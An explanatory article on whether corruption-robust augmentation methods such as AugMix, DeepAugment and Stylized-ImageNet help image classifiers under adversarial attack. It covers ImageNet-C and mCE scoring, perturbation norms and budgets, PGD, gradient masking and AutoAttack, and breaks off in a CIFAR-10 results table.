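# How corruption-robust image augmentation (AugMix, DeepAugment, Stylized-ImageNet, Gaussian noise) holds up under adversarial attack

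## Image corruptions, renditions and adversarial attacks

Corruption-robust image augmentation trains image classifiers to stay accurate when a picture is noisy, foggy, out of focus or drawn by hand. Each method alters the training images but keeps their labels, so that the classifier learns to ignore the alteration. The best-known methods are AugMix, which blends chains of simple edits such as shifts and posterising; DeepAugment, which passes images through a deliberately damaged image-processing network; Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints photographs in the style of paintings; and plain Gaussian noise. These methods are meant mostly for accidental distortions. In an adversarial attack, the attacker computes a change to a specific image that is too small for a person to notice but makes a specific classifier wrong.

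An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values, usually scaled to between 0 and 1, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most of the research uses two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes, each represented by 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, which networks usually receive at 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers per photograph. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly.

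Training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to minimise the average loss over all training images. The loss for one image is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Nothing in that average rewards correct answers on images unlike the training set. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this is perhaps the simplest explanation of why classifiers are brittle. Nearly all training includes some mild augmentation, typically random crops and mirror flips. A standard model, also called vanilla, nominal or baseline, is trained with no other augmentation.

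### Measuring accidental distortion

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the usual test of corruption robustness. It applies 15 types of distortion to the ImageNet validation photographs, covering noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five severities, giving 75 distorted versions of the test set. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Researchers may train on other distortions but are not supposed to train on these, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier handles distortions it has not seen in training.

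CIFAR-10-C results are usually a plain average of accuracy or error. ImageNet-C has its own score, the mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better. For each corruption type, one adds up the classifier's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as a fixed baseline. The mCE is the average of these ratios over the 15 types, expressed as a percentage.

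| Corruption | New model, mean error over five severities | AlexNet, mean error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50% | 80% | 62.5% |
| Brightness | 30% | 50% | 60.0% |

The mCE here is 61.25, while the plain average error is 40%. Dividing by AlexNet's error also changes how much an improvement counts. Reducing the error by ten points would lower the noise ratio by 12.5 points but the brightness ratio by 20, because AlexNet makes fewer errors on brightness. A plain average and an mCE can therefore rank two models differently, and some papers, including *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), report both.

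AlexNet's mCE is 100 by construction. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured 76.7 for a standard ResNet-50, the convolutional network that most later studies use. Much of that improvement came from better accuracy in general, since ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%). When they counted only the additional errors that corruption causes, ResNet-50 was slightly worse than AlexNet, at 105. A lower mCE can therefore reflect better general accuracy without any special tolerance for corruption.

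ImageNet-R (R for renditions) contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, origami figures and similar depictions of 200 ImageNet classes, whereas ImageNet-C contains algorithmically distorted photographs. Hendrycks et al. (2020) collected the renditions for *The Many Faces of Robustness*, mostly from Flickr. Paid annotators and then graduate students checked the labels. ImageNet's annotators were told to exclude renditions, so the ImageNet training set contains few of them. A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs from the 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

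### Adversarial examples, norms and budgets

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, with the aim of making the network give a wrong output. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class, and found one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet labelled a set of visibly different photographs "ostrich" after changes a viewer could hardly see.

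The same team compared these computed changes with random ones on handwritten digits. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range of pixel values, left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was 51%. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, so the direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple explanation of how tiny changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. A linear classifier multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every product shifts the sum in the same direction. The total shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image, which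 has 3,072 inputs, m = 0.1 and ε = 2/255 shift the score by about 2.4, although each pixel value changes by less than one hundredth of its range. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way, and their one-step attack based on this idea fooled a wide variety of models.

Comparing attacks requires knowing how large a change each may make to an image. This limit is the budget, written ε, and it applies to a norm, which measures the size of the change δ that the attacker adds. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. Digital images commonly store each value in 255 steps, so an L-infinity budget of 2/255 lets the attacker change every value by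 at most two steps. Changing every value by the full two steps gives an L2 length of about 0.43 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 3.0 on an ImageNet image, because the ImageNet image has 49 times as many values. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without the norm and the image size.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack within the budget. Suppose a model labels 760 of 1,000 clean images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 700 of those. Its robust accuracy is then 6%. The true figure may be lower, because the remaining 60 images may have adversarial versions that the attack failed to find. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and a stronger attack gives a tighter one. The two attacks that matter most in this literature are projected gradient descent (PGD), which raises the loss in repeated small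 steps, and AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

### Average case and worst case

Augmentation and adversarial attack correspond to two different quantities. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write them in almost the same notation. Let h be the classifier, x an image with correct label y, and ℓ the loss. Training with random distortions minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),\,y)\big]\Big],$$

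where 𝔼 denotes an average and r is a known distribution from which one draws the distortion δ. Robustness to attack concerns

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell(h(x+\delta),\,y)\Big],$$

where Δ is the set of changes that the budget allows. Both formulas average over images. They differ in what happens around each image: the average-case risk takes the typical loss over random distortions, and the worst-case risk takes the highest loss that any permitted change can cause. In the second formula the maximum sits inside the average, so the attacker may choose a new change for every image. (Fog and blur are not simple additions to an image, but the contrast carries over if a distorted image takes the place of x + δ.)

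Average-case and worst-case error can differ by nearly 100 percentage points. If one random distortion in 10,000 makes a classifier mislabel a photograph, its average-case error on that photograph is 0.01% and its worst-case error is 100%.

Low worst-case risk on Δ does guarantee low average risk for any random distortion that stays inside Δ, because a maximum is never smaller than an average over the same set. But most of ImageNet-C lies far outside the sets that attackers use. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a pixel value by about 25 of the 255 steps, while a 2/255 budget allows at most two. High corruption accuracy therefore does not mathematically guarantee high robust accuracy, or the reverse. If they rise together, some property of trained networks must be responsible.

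Adversarial training is the defence built for the worst case, and it minimises the second formula directly. Each training step attacks the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form with a one-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its present form, with PGD as the attack, and reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest adversaries. On ImageNet, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, passed 60% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 with a newer type of network, the Swin Transformer. Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, which in their tests fell from 75.9% to 66.1% for a ResNet-50, and it requires a lot of computation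 because every training step includes an attack.

### Why researchers expected the two to go together

One explanation for why classifiers fail under both corruptions and attacks is that they rely on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one matching the shape 95.9% of the time. When a ResNet-50 did so, it chose the one matching the texture 77.9% of the time. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture no longer indicates the class, the same network chose shape 81% of the time. It also withstood most of the distortions tested, though not blur, without having been trained on any of them. Bad weather and attackers can both easily disturb surface texture,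 so a classifier that relies on it less might be expected to resist both corruptions and attacks.

A related explanation involves spatial frequency. An image's low frequencies are its broad patches of light and colour, and its high frequencies are its finest detail. Yin and colleagues kept only the high frequencies of ImageNet images, which left them almost invisible to a person, but networks trained and tested on these images still reached about 50% accuracy. This fine detail therefore predicts the class, but it is easily corrupted. They also found that adversarial perturbations against a standard model concentrate in the higher frequencies.

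This fits the argument of Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that adversarial examples stem from "non-robust features", patterns that are highly predictive but brittle and that people cannot interpret. In one experiment, they altered images adversarially towards a wrong class, relabelled them with that class and trained a network on them. The network still did well on ordinary test images, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. This account is probably incomplete. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples use no such features and result only from flaws in a particular set of weights. Augmentation that makes a network rely less on brittle features would have no obvious effect on those examples.

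*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, attributes many of deep learning's failures to a single problem: networks learn whatever cue is enough for the training data.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made the most explicit prediction in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, using a geometric argument about the set of all inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly distorted image falls outside this set, and adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean image lies further than ε from it. If the boundary of the set runs close to ordinary images, both are low. They called the two failures "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon" and concluded that methods that push the boundary away should also help against noise, and vice versa.

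Early evidence also showed that robustness to corruption and robustness to attack do not always go together. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence against attack that other researchers had already broken, and found that its predictions flipped 41% less often under small changes such as slight tilts and shifts in brightness. Yin and colleagues reported that adversarial training cut accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption of CIFAR-10-C from 85.66% to 55.29%. They also attributed this to frequency, since fog and loss of contrast affect the low frequencies that an adversarially trained network relies on more heavily. But frequency cannot fully explain the result, because a network they trained on noise with the same frequency profile as fog became worse at recognising images in fog.

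Results for adversarially trained ImageNet models are equally mixed. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Liu and colleagues had a worse mCE than the standard one, 84.7 against 76.7, but higher accuracy on ImageNet-R, 40.3% against 35.4%. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a different adversarially trained model and found it worse on ImageNet-R as well. That model had lost much of its clean accuracy, which may explain the different result. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier studies and found no agreement on whether adversarial training helps against corruptions.

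The discussion so far mainly concerns how adversarial training affects robustness to corruptions. Corruption-robust augmentation may not affect adversarial robustness in the same way, and here the shared-cause accounts and the formulas lead to different expectations. If texture, fine detail or a nearby decision boundary causes both failures, augmentation that fixes one should at least reduce the other. But Robey and colleagues state that augmentation with random distortions fails to make classifiers "sufficiently robust to small perturbations", which leaves room for an improvement too small to count as a defence. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model that improves on corruptions and renditions also improves under attack, and up to what perturbation budget.

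## How AugMix, DeepAugment and Stylized-ImageNet work and what they gain

AugMix, DeepAugment and Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) train a network on altered copies of its training photographs. AugMix makes the copies during training with ordinary image edits. DeepAugment and SIN make them beforehand with a second neural network and store them on disk. These details matter for the attack results because the same name can refer to several training procedures whose scores differ by several points.

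### AugMix

Networks trained on one kind of distortion tend to memorise it and still perform poorly on others. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) is therefore designed to produce a wide variety of altered images from a small set of edits. Applying many edits in a row gives variety but soon makes the picture unrealistic, so AugMix makes several lightly edited versions of each picture and blends them.

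After the usual random crop and mirror flip, the procedure for one image x is as follows:

1. Draw one, two or three operations at random, each number being equally likely, and apply them to x in sequence. This sequence is a chain.
2. Do the same twice more, starting from x each time, to get three edited versions.
3. Draw three weights that add up to 1, and average the three versions with them. The weights come from a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) distribution, under which every such set of weights is equally likely.
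4. Draw a number m from a Beta(1, 1) distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and use it to blend the average with the original.

With cᵢ for the chains and wᵢ for their weights, the result is

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x).$$

The operations come from AutoAugment, an earlier system that searched automatically for helpful augmentations. MosaicML's *AugMix*, a documentation page for a training library, lists the nine used when the test is ImageNet-C. Five shift or shear the image horizontally or vertically, or rotate it. The other four change pixel values: solarising inverts the bright ones, posterising reduces the number of distinct levels, equalising spreads the values evenly, and autocontrast stretches them over the full range. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues left out contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out part of the image)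 because these overlap with the test corruptions. They also used no noise or blur. Some overlap remains, since autocontrast and equalising also change contrast.

Each operation also gets a random strength. According to *Fed-AugMix* (2024), this strength is the operation's maximum multiplied by a level divided by 10, where the level is drawn uniformly between 0.1 and a severity setting. With a severity of 3 and a maximum rotation of 30 degrees, no single rotation exceeds 9 degrees.

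*Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) writes out one draw from a variant of this pipeline, with chains of two, one and two operations, and the example here follows the same pattern. The first chain shears and then rotates the photograph, the second equalises it, and the third posterises and then shifts it. At one position, the original pixel value is 0.60, and the three chains give 0.40, 0.80 and 0.50. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average is 0.54. If m is 0.4, the final value is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.54 = 0.564. The whole image looks rather like a multiple exposure, with the original still clearly visible. The pixel has changed by about 9/255, far more than an attacker with a budget of 2/255 may change it.

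AugMix also changes the loss. For every photograph the procedure runs twice, and the network predicts class probabilities for the original and for both altered versions. Call these predictions p₀, p₁ and p₂, and their average M. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far they disagree:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2)=\tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\big),$$

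where KL[p‖M] is the sum over all classes of p log(p/M). Training then minimises

$$\ell(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2),$$

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, y is the correct label and λ sets the weight of the second term. Take a problem with two classes in which the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.8 on one altered version and 0.4 on the other. The average is 0.7 and the divergence is about 0.11. It would be zero if all three predictions agreed, and it can never exceed log 3, or about 1.1, so a single wild prediction cannot dominate training.

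The correct label appears only in the first term, which is computed on the original photograph. The altered versions affect training only through the second term, which pulls their predictions and the original's together. AugMix therefore directly rewards a classifier for keeping its predictions stable when the image changes slightly, which a defence against attack must also do.

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues measured what each part of AugMix contributes on CIFAR-10-C, using a Wide ResNet, a type of convolutional network. The standard model had an average error of 26.9%. Random chains of edits alone lowered it to 17.0%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 14.7%. Chains with blending but no consistency loss reached 13.1%, and the full method reached 11.2%. Most of the gain comes from varied edits, but blending and the loss both help. Averaged over four types of network, AugMix reduced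 the error from 29.0% to 12.5% and left clean error about the same (5.1% against 5.4%). In the same comparison, adversarial training lowered the corruption error only to 27.2% and raised clean error to 17.3%.

They also added waves of a single spatial frequency to the CIFAR-10 test images, one frequency at a time. The standard model handled low frequencies well, but its error exceeded 80% at high ones. The AugMix model did just as well at low frequencies and much better at middle and high ones. Yin and colleagues had found that attacks on standard models concentrate in the higher frequencies, so this result suggests that AugMix might help somewhat against attacks. It is only weak evidence, because the test added the same waves to every image, while an attacker designs a separate change for each.

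Software libraries do not always implement *AugMix* as the paper tested it. PyTorch's current default and MosaicML's default both include the brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness operations that the original experiments left out. Because these operations are close to the test corruptions, ImageNet-C scores for models trained with these defaults are not comparable with the published ones. MosaicML also omits the consistency loss, because it triples the number of images processed in each update. Without that loss, MosaicML found that clean accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 0.5 points, compared with the 1.5 that Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues reported for the full method.

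### DeepAugment

AugMix can only produce blends of its nine edits. In the paper that introduced ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues obtained more varied distortions by damaging two existing image-to-image neural networks. Each network takes in a picture and normally returns one that closely resembles it. EDSR is a super-resolution network that adds detail to its input, and CAE is an autoencoder that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it.

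DeepAugment alters the weights of such a network, for example by setting them to zero, reversing their signs or transposing them. It also alters the activations, the values that pass from layer to layer, for example by reversing the signs of a random selection. The output still shows the same object, but with strange colours, smears or patterns. Hendrycks and colleagues did not choose these distortions carefully, and took the results as evidence that a diverse mixture works without tuning.

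DeepAugment's pseudocode works roughly as follows. It starts with the network's original weights and applies a random subset of the weight distortions. It then passes each image through the distorted network, with a new random set of activation distortions each time, and saves the result. Before each new image, there is a 5% chance that it restores the original weights and draws new weight distortions, so one set of distorted weights is used for about 20 images on average.

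DeepAugment passes every training photograph through a damaged EDSR and a damaged CAE, which produces two distorted copies of the dataset. Together with the originals, this expands ImageNet's 1.28 million training images to about 3.84 million, and the classifier then trains on all of them in the normal way. Unlike AugMix, which edits a photograph afresh each time it comes up, DeepAugment makes its copies once, before training. It does this because training handles images in batches, and sending a whole batch through one damaged network would distort every image in it in the same way.

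Both source networks contribute. The mCE was 64.0 with EDSR alone, 67.0 with CAE alone and 60.4 with both. On ImageNet-R, CAE alone did better than EDSR alone, with an error of 58.5% against 60.3% (though the gap printed beside the 60.3% implies 63.0%). The two networks also help with different corruptions. EDSR cut the AlexNet-scaled error on pixelated images from 77 to 46, while CAE, although it is a compression network, did not help with JPEG compression (78 against 77).

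Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a version, Noise2Net, that needs no trained image-to-image network. It passes each image through a small network with random weights that change every batch, and adds the output to the image. Training with Noise2Net gave an ImageNet-R error of 57.6%, slightly below the 57.8% from EDSR and CAE together, and combining all three lowered the error to 56.0%. The benefit evidently does not depend on what EDSR and CAE learnt about images.

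### Stylized-ImageNet

SIN is designed more specifically to stop networks from relying on texture. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the texture bias they had found came from the training photographs, where texture is often enough to identify the object, rather than from the networks' design.

They tested this with BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only use small patches of an image and cannot relate distant parts to each other. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. When trained and tested on SIN, the same design reached only 10.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Small patches are therefore often enough to classify ImageNet photographs, but SIN requires a network to use larger structures.

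To make SIN, they gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting, chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The technique is adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), a fast form of style transfer. An encoder network turns the photograph and the painting into feature maps, grids of numbers that record where particular visual patterns occur. For each feature map, with f_c from the photograph and f_s from the painting, AdaIN computes

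$$\sigma(f_s)\,\frac{f_c-\mu(f_c)}{\sigma(f_c)}+\mu(f_s),$$

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. A decoder network turns the new feature maps back into a picture. If a map from the photograph contains the values 2, 4 and 6, and the painting's map has a mean of 10 and twice the standard deviation, the new values are 6, 10 and 14. The high and low points stay where they were, which preserves the layout of the object, while the overall level and spread now match the painting. As Chun and Park (2021), in *StyleAugment*, explain, the method assumes that these simple statistics represent an image's texture.

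Geirhos and colleagues trained three versions of ResNet-50 on this data, each starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. They trained the first on SIN alone for 60 passes through the data, and the second on SIN and ImageNet combined, a dataset twice the size, for 45 passes. To make the third, which they called Shape-ResNet, they trained the second for another 60 passes on ImageNet alone.

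| Training data | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (standard model) | 23.9% | 76.7 |
| SIN only | 39.8% | 77.3 |
| SIN and ImageNet | 25.4% | 69.3 |
| SIN and ImageNet, then ImageNet | 23.3% | 73.8 |

The network trained on SIN alone has almost the same mCE as the standard model, but only because large gains and losses cancel out. Its scaled error is lower on Gaussian noise (71.2 against 79.8) but much higher on defocus blur (88.8 against 74.7), brightness (79.0 against 56.6) and JPEG compression (89.3 against 76.8). Some of these losses reflect its poor overall accuracy, since it misclassifies 39.8% of clean photographs.

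Training on both datasets recovers nearly all of the clean accuracy and gives the best mCE. It improves robustness to all of the 15 corruption types except zoom blur and brightness. Further training on ordinary photographs then raises clean accuracy slightly above the standard model's, but loses 4.5 of the 7.4 points of mCE improvement gained from the stylised images. The robustness evidently declines once the network can use texture again. A result for "the SIN model" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the three models was used.

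Chun and Park criticise SIN for giving each photograph the style of only one painting, which limits variety, and for using paintings so different from photographs that the stylised image often loses the object. Their own method borrows styles from other photographs in the same training batch. On a simplified version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, a smaller ResNet trained on SIN reached 61.1% accuracy under corruption, up from 54.2% for a standard model, but its clean accuracy fell from 90.8% to 88.4%. With styles from photographs, accuracy was 65.3% under corruption and 93.8% on clean images. The loss of clean accuracy therefore seems to come from the paintings rather than from style transfer itself.

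### Results on corruptions and renditions

Hendrycks and colleagues compared all these methods on ResNet-50. Their style-transfer model appears to be the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on both SIN and ImageNet, because the two have the same clean error, mCE and error on each of the 15 corruptions after rounding.

| Training | Clean error | mCE | ImageNet-R error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 76.7 | 63.9% |
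| SIN and ImageNet | 25.4% | 69.3 | 58.5% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6 | 53.2% |

The AugMix paper reports a higher mCE than the table above, 68.4, but its standard model's mCE was also higher, at 80.6, despite having the same clean error of 23.9%. Ecosyste.ms' *AugMix*, an index entry that reproduces the project's own notes, lists a publicly released network with an mCE of 65.3 and a clean accuracy of 77.53%, which matches the AugMix row in the table. AugMix improves on the standard model by a similar amount in both cases, 12.2 points in the paper and 11.4 in the table. Comparing the paper's 68.4 with the table's 76.7 would understate the improvement by several points.

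SIN's gains are also consistent between papers. In the AugMix paper, a network trained from scratch on ImageNet and a milder form of stylised images had an mCE of 73.3, which is 7.3 points better than that paper's standard model. Geirhos and colleagues had found a gain of 7.4. Combining SIN with AugMix brought the mCE in the AugMix paper down to 64.9, but clean error was higher than with AugMix alone (25.2% against 22.4%).

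These networks have the same architecture but different training schedules. The AugMix network trained for 180 passes through ImageNet and processed three versions of every photograph, while DeepAugment used three times as many images. Longer training might explain part of the improvement, but probably not most of it. In the AugMix paper, AutoAugment also trained for 180 passes, without the operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, and had a higher mCE than AugMix (72.7 against 68.4).

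DeepAugment and AugMix combine well because they have different strengths. DeepAugment is much better on noise, with a scaled error of 49 on Gaussian noise against 67 for AugMix. AugMix is better on motion blur (59 against 65) and zoom blur (64 against 76). The combination beats both methods on 14 of the 15 corruption types, all except brightness. On ImageNet-R their gains almost add up, with AugMix alone lowering the error by 5.0 points, DeepAugment alone by 6.1, and the combination by 10.7.

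Better general object recognition does not explain the results on renditions, because the combined model's error on ordinary photographs from the same 200 classes was 8.0%, against 7.9% for the standard model. The combined model still misclassified more than half of the renditions. ResNet-152, a bigger network trained without any of these methods, had an mCE of 69.3 and an ImageNet-R error of 58.7%, about the same as ResNet-50 trained with SIN. The benefits of size and augmentation also combine. Training ResNeXt-101, an even larger network, with DeepAugment and AugMix reduced its mCE from 66.7 to 44.5 and its ImageNet-R error from 57.5% to 47.9%.

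Simpler noise augmentation has a narrower effect. Speckle noise, which is similar to Gaussian noise but changes bright pixels more than dark ones, reduced the mCE to 68.3 but the ImageNet-R error only to 62.1%. Much of its improvement was on the noise corruptions.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the combination on 1,000 photographs with real rather than simulated blur. Error fell from 58.7% for the standard model to 51.7%, so the gains are not limited to artificial distortions. However, networks trained to recognise types of business from North American street photographs of shopfronts made about twice as many errors on French ones, and augmentation hardly changed this. AugMix lowered the error in France from 56.7% to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1% and style transfer to 59.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that diverse augmentation mainly helps when texture and local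 image statistics change, which supports the texture-bias explanation but also shows its limits.

### Random alterations and the model in training

None of these methods computes a perturbation against the model it is training. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, describe AugMix and DeepAugment as defences that work "in expectation" over a distribution of corruptions. They write an idealised form of DeepAugment as

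$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi_i}(x_i)),\,y_i\big),\qquad \phi_i\sim\beta,$$

where f_θ is the classifier with weights θ, c_φ is the image-to-image network with damaged weights φ, and β is the distribution from which the damage comes. This is the average-case risk from the previous section, with a damaged network in place of added noise. The important point is that β does not depend on θ. Whatever the classifier has learnt so far, and wherever its weaknesses lie, the distortions come from the same distribution.

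DeepAugment and SIN create their altered images before the classifier's training begins, so those images can't depend on the classifier. AugMix makes its images during training but chooses the operations and blending weights at random. As Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) point out in *AugMax*, it doesn't use backpropagation to set these weights. Backpropagation calculates how the loss responds to each number in a network or an image, and most attacks use it to find a harmful change. AugMix's consistency loss does depend on the classifier's predictions, but it compares them only on randomly augmented images.

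The AugMix model's better results at high frequencies suggest that a classifier could still become more robust in directions that the random edits never sampled. Training without an attack is also much faster. Wang and colleagues estimate that conventional adversarial training takes about ten times as long as AugMix.

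## How the attacks measure robustness and why the budget decides the result

An attack on a trained classifier searches for the inner maximum of the worst-case formula, one image at a time. No practical method finds that maximum exactly for a large network, so reported robust accuracy depends on how well the attack searches as well as on the classifier. It also depends heavily on how much the attack may change the image.

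### Projected gradient descent

PGD starts at the original image, or at a random point near it, and changes it step by step. Backpropagation gives the gradient, which shows for every pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The attack moves all the values in the direction that raises the loss and, if the result lies outside the budget, returns to the nearest image inside. For an L-infinity budget, one step is

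$$x^{(k+1)}=P_S\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(h(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big),$$

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps, η is the step size and S is the set of permitted images. Because the formula uses only the sign of the gradient, every value moves by exactly η. The projection P_S then clips each value to within ε of the original and to between 0 and 1. For an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shortens the whole change if it is too long.

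Suppose a pixel value is 100 out of 255, the budget is 4 and the step size is 3. Two upward steps take the value to 103 and then to 106, which the projection clips to 104. If the gradient then changes sign, the third step lowers the value to 101. Recomputing the gradient at every step lets the attack correct its direction as the image changes.

The step size matters because ten steps of 0.1/255 can never get further than 1/255 from the starting point, while very large steps keep jumping from one edge of the budget to the other. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran 1,000 steps of PGD with seven fixed step sizes against adversarially trained networks. The loss soon levelled off, and an attack that adapted its step size reached higher values. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of an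 attack's strength. In one test by Liu and colleagues, an adversarially trained network kept 57.1% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD but only 55.7% under a single-step attack.

PGD can stop at a minor peak of the loss, so researchers often restart it from several random points and count an image as robust only if every run fails. This can work very well but takes a lot of computation. The most thorough evaluation that Croce and Hein re-examined used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. It was the only one of 49 that their own attack did not improve on, with robust accuracy of 52.81% in the original evaluation and 52.84% under their attack.

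### Gradient masking

Sometimes PGD fails because the gradients are useless, even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. This is called gradient masking, and it can make a fragile model look robust.

Overconfidence is one cause. A network first computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. With z for the logits and p for the probabilities, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

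$$\nabla_x \ell=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

If the network gives the correct class y a probability of almost 1, every term in the gradient is close to zero. In a two-class problem where the correct logit leads by 5, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.7%. Multiplying both logits by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but it raises the lead to 500 and makes the wrong class's probability so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD does not move.

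Croce and Hein found a published defence on CIFAR-10 whose gradient was zero in almost every entry. A version of PGD using the cross-entropy loss only reduced its accuracy from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective, and their full set of attacks reduced accuracy to 40.22%.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers would not have to tune an attack for every model. It combines four attacks with fixed settings.

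The first is APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. It uses the cross-entropy loss and takes 100 steps, starting with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. At set checkpoints, the first after 22 steps, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best image found so far.

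The second attack is APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{j\neq y} z_j \;-\; z_y}{z_{(1)} \;-\; z_{(3)}},$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the three largest logits are 10, 7 and 4 and the first belongs to the correct class, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so this form of overconfidence no longer hides the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss, which tries to push the image into each of the nine likeliest wrong classes in turn.

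FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, rather than the change that most increases the loss within a fixed budget. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current image and moves the image towards that boundary. The attack succeeds if the change it finds fits the budget. Square, the fourth attack, uses only the scores that the classifier returns, not its gradients. It tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

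AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. The following results from Croce and Hein are for CIFAR-10 models at an L-infinity budget of about 8/255. The first model is Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, and the others are defences from later papers.

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
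| Adversarially trained | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
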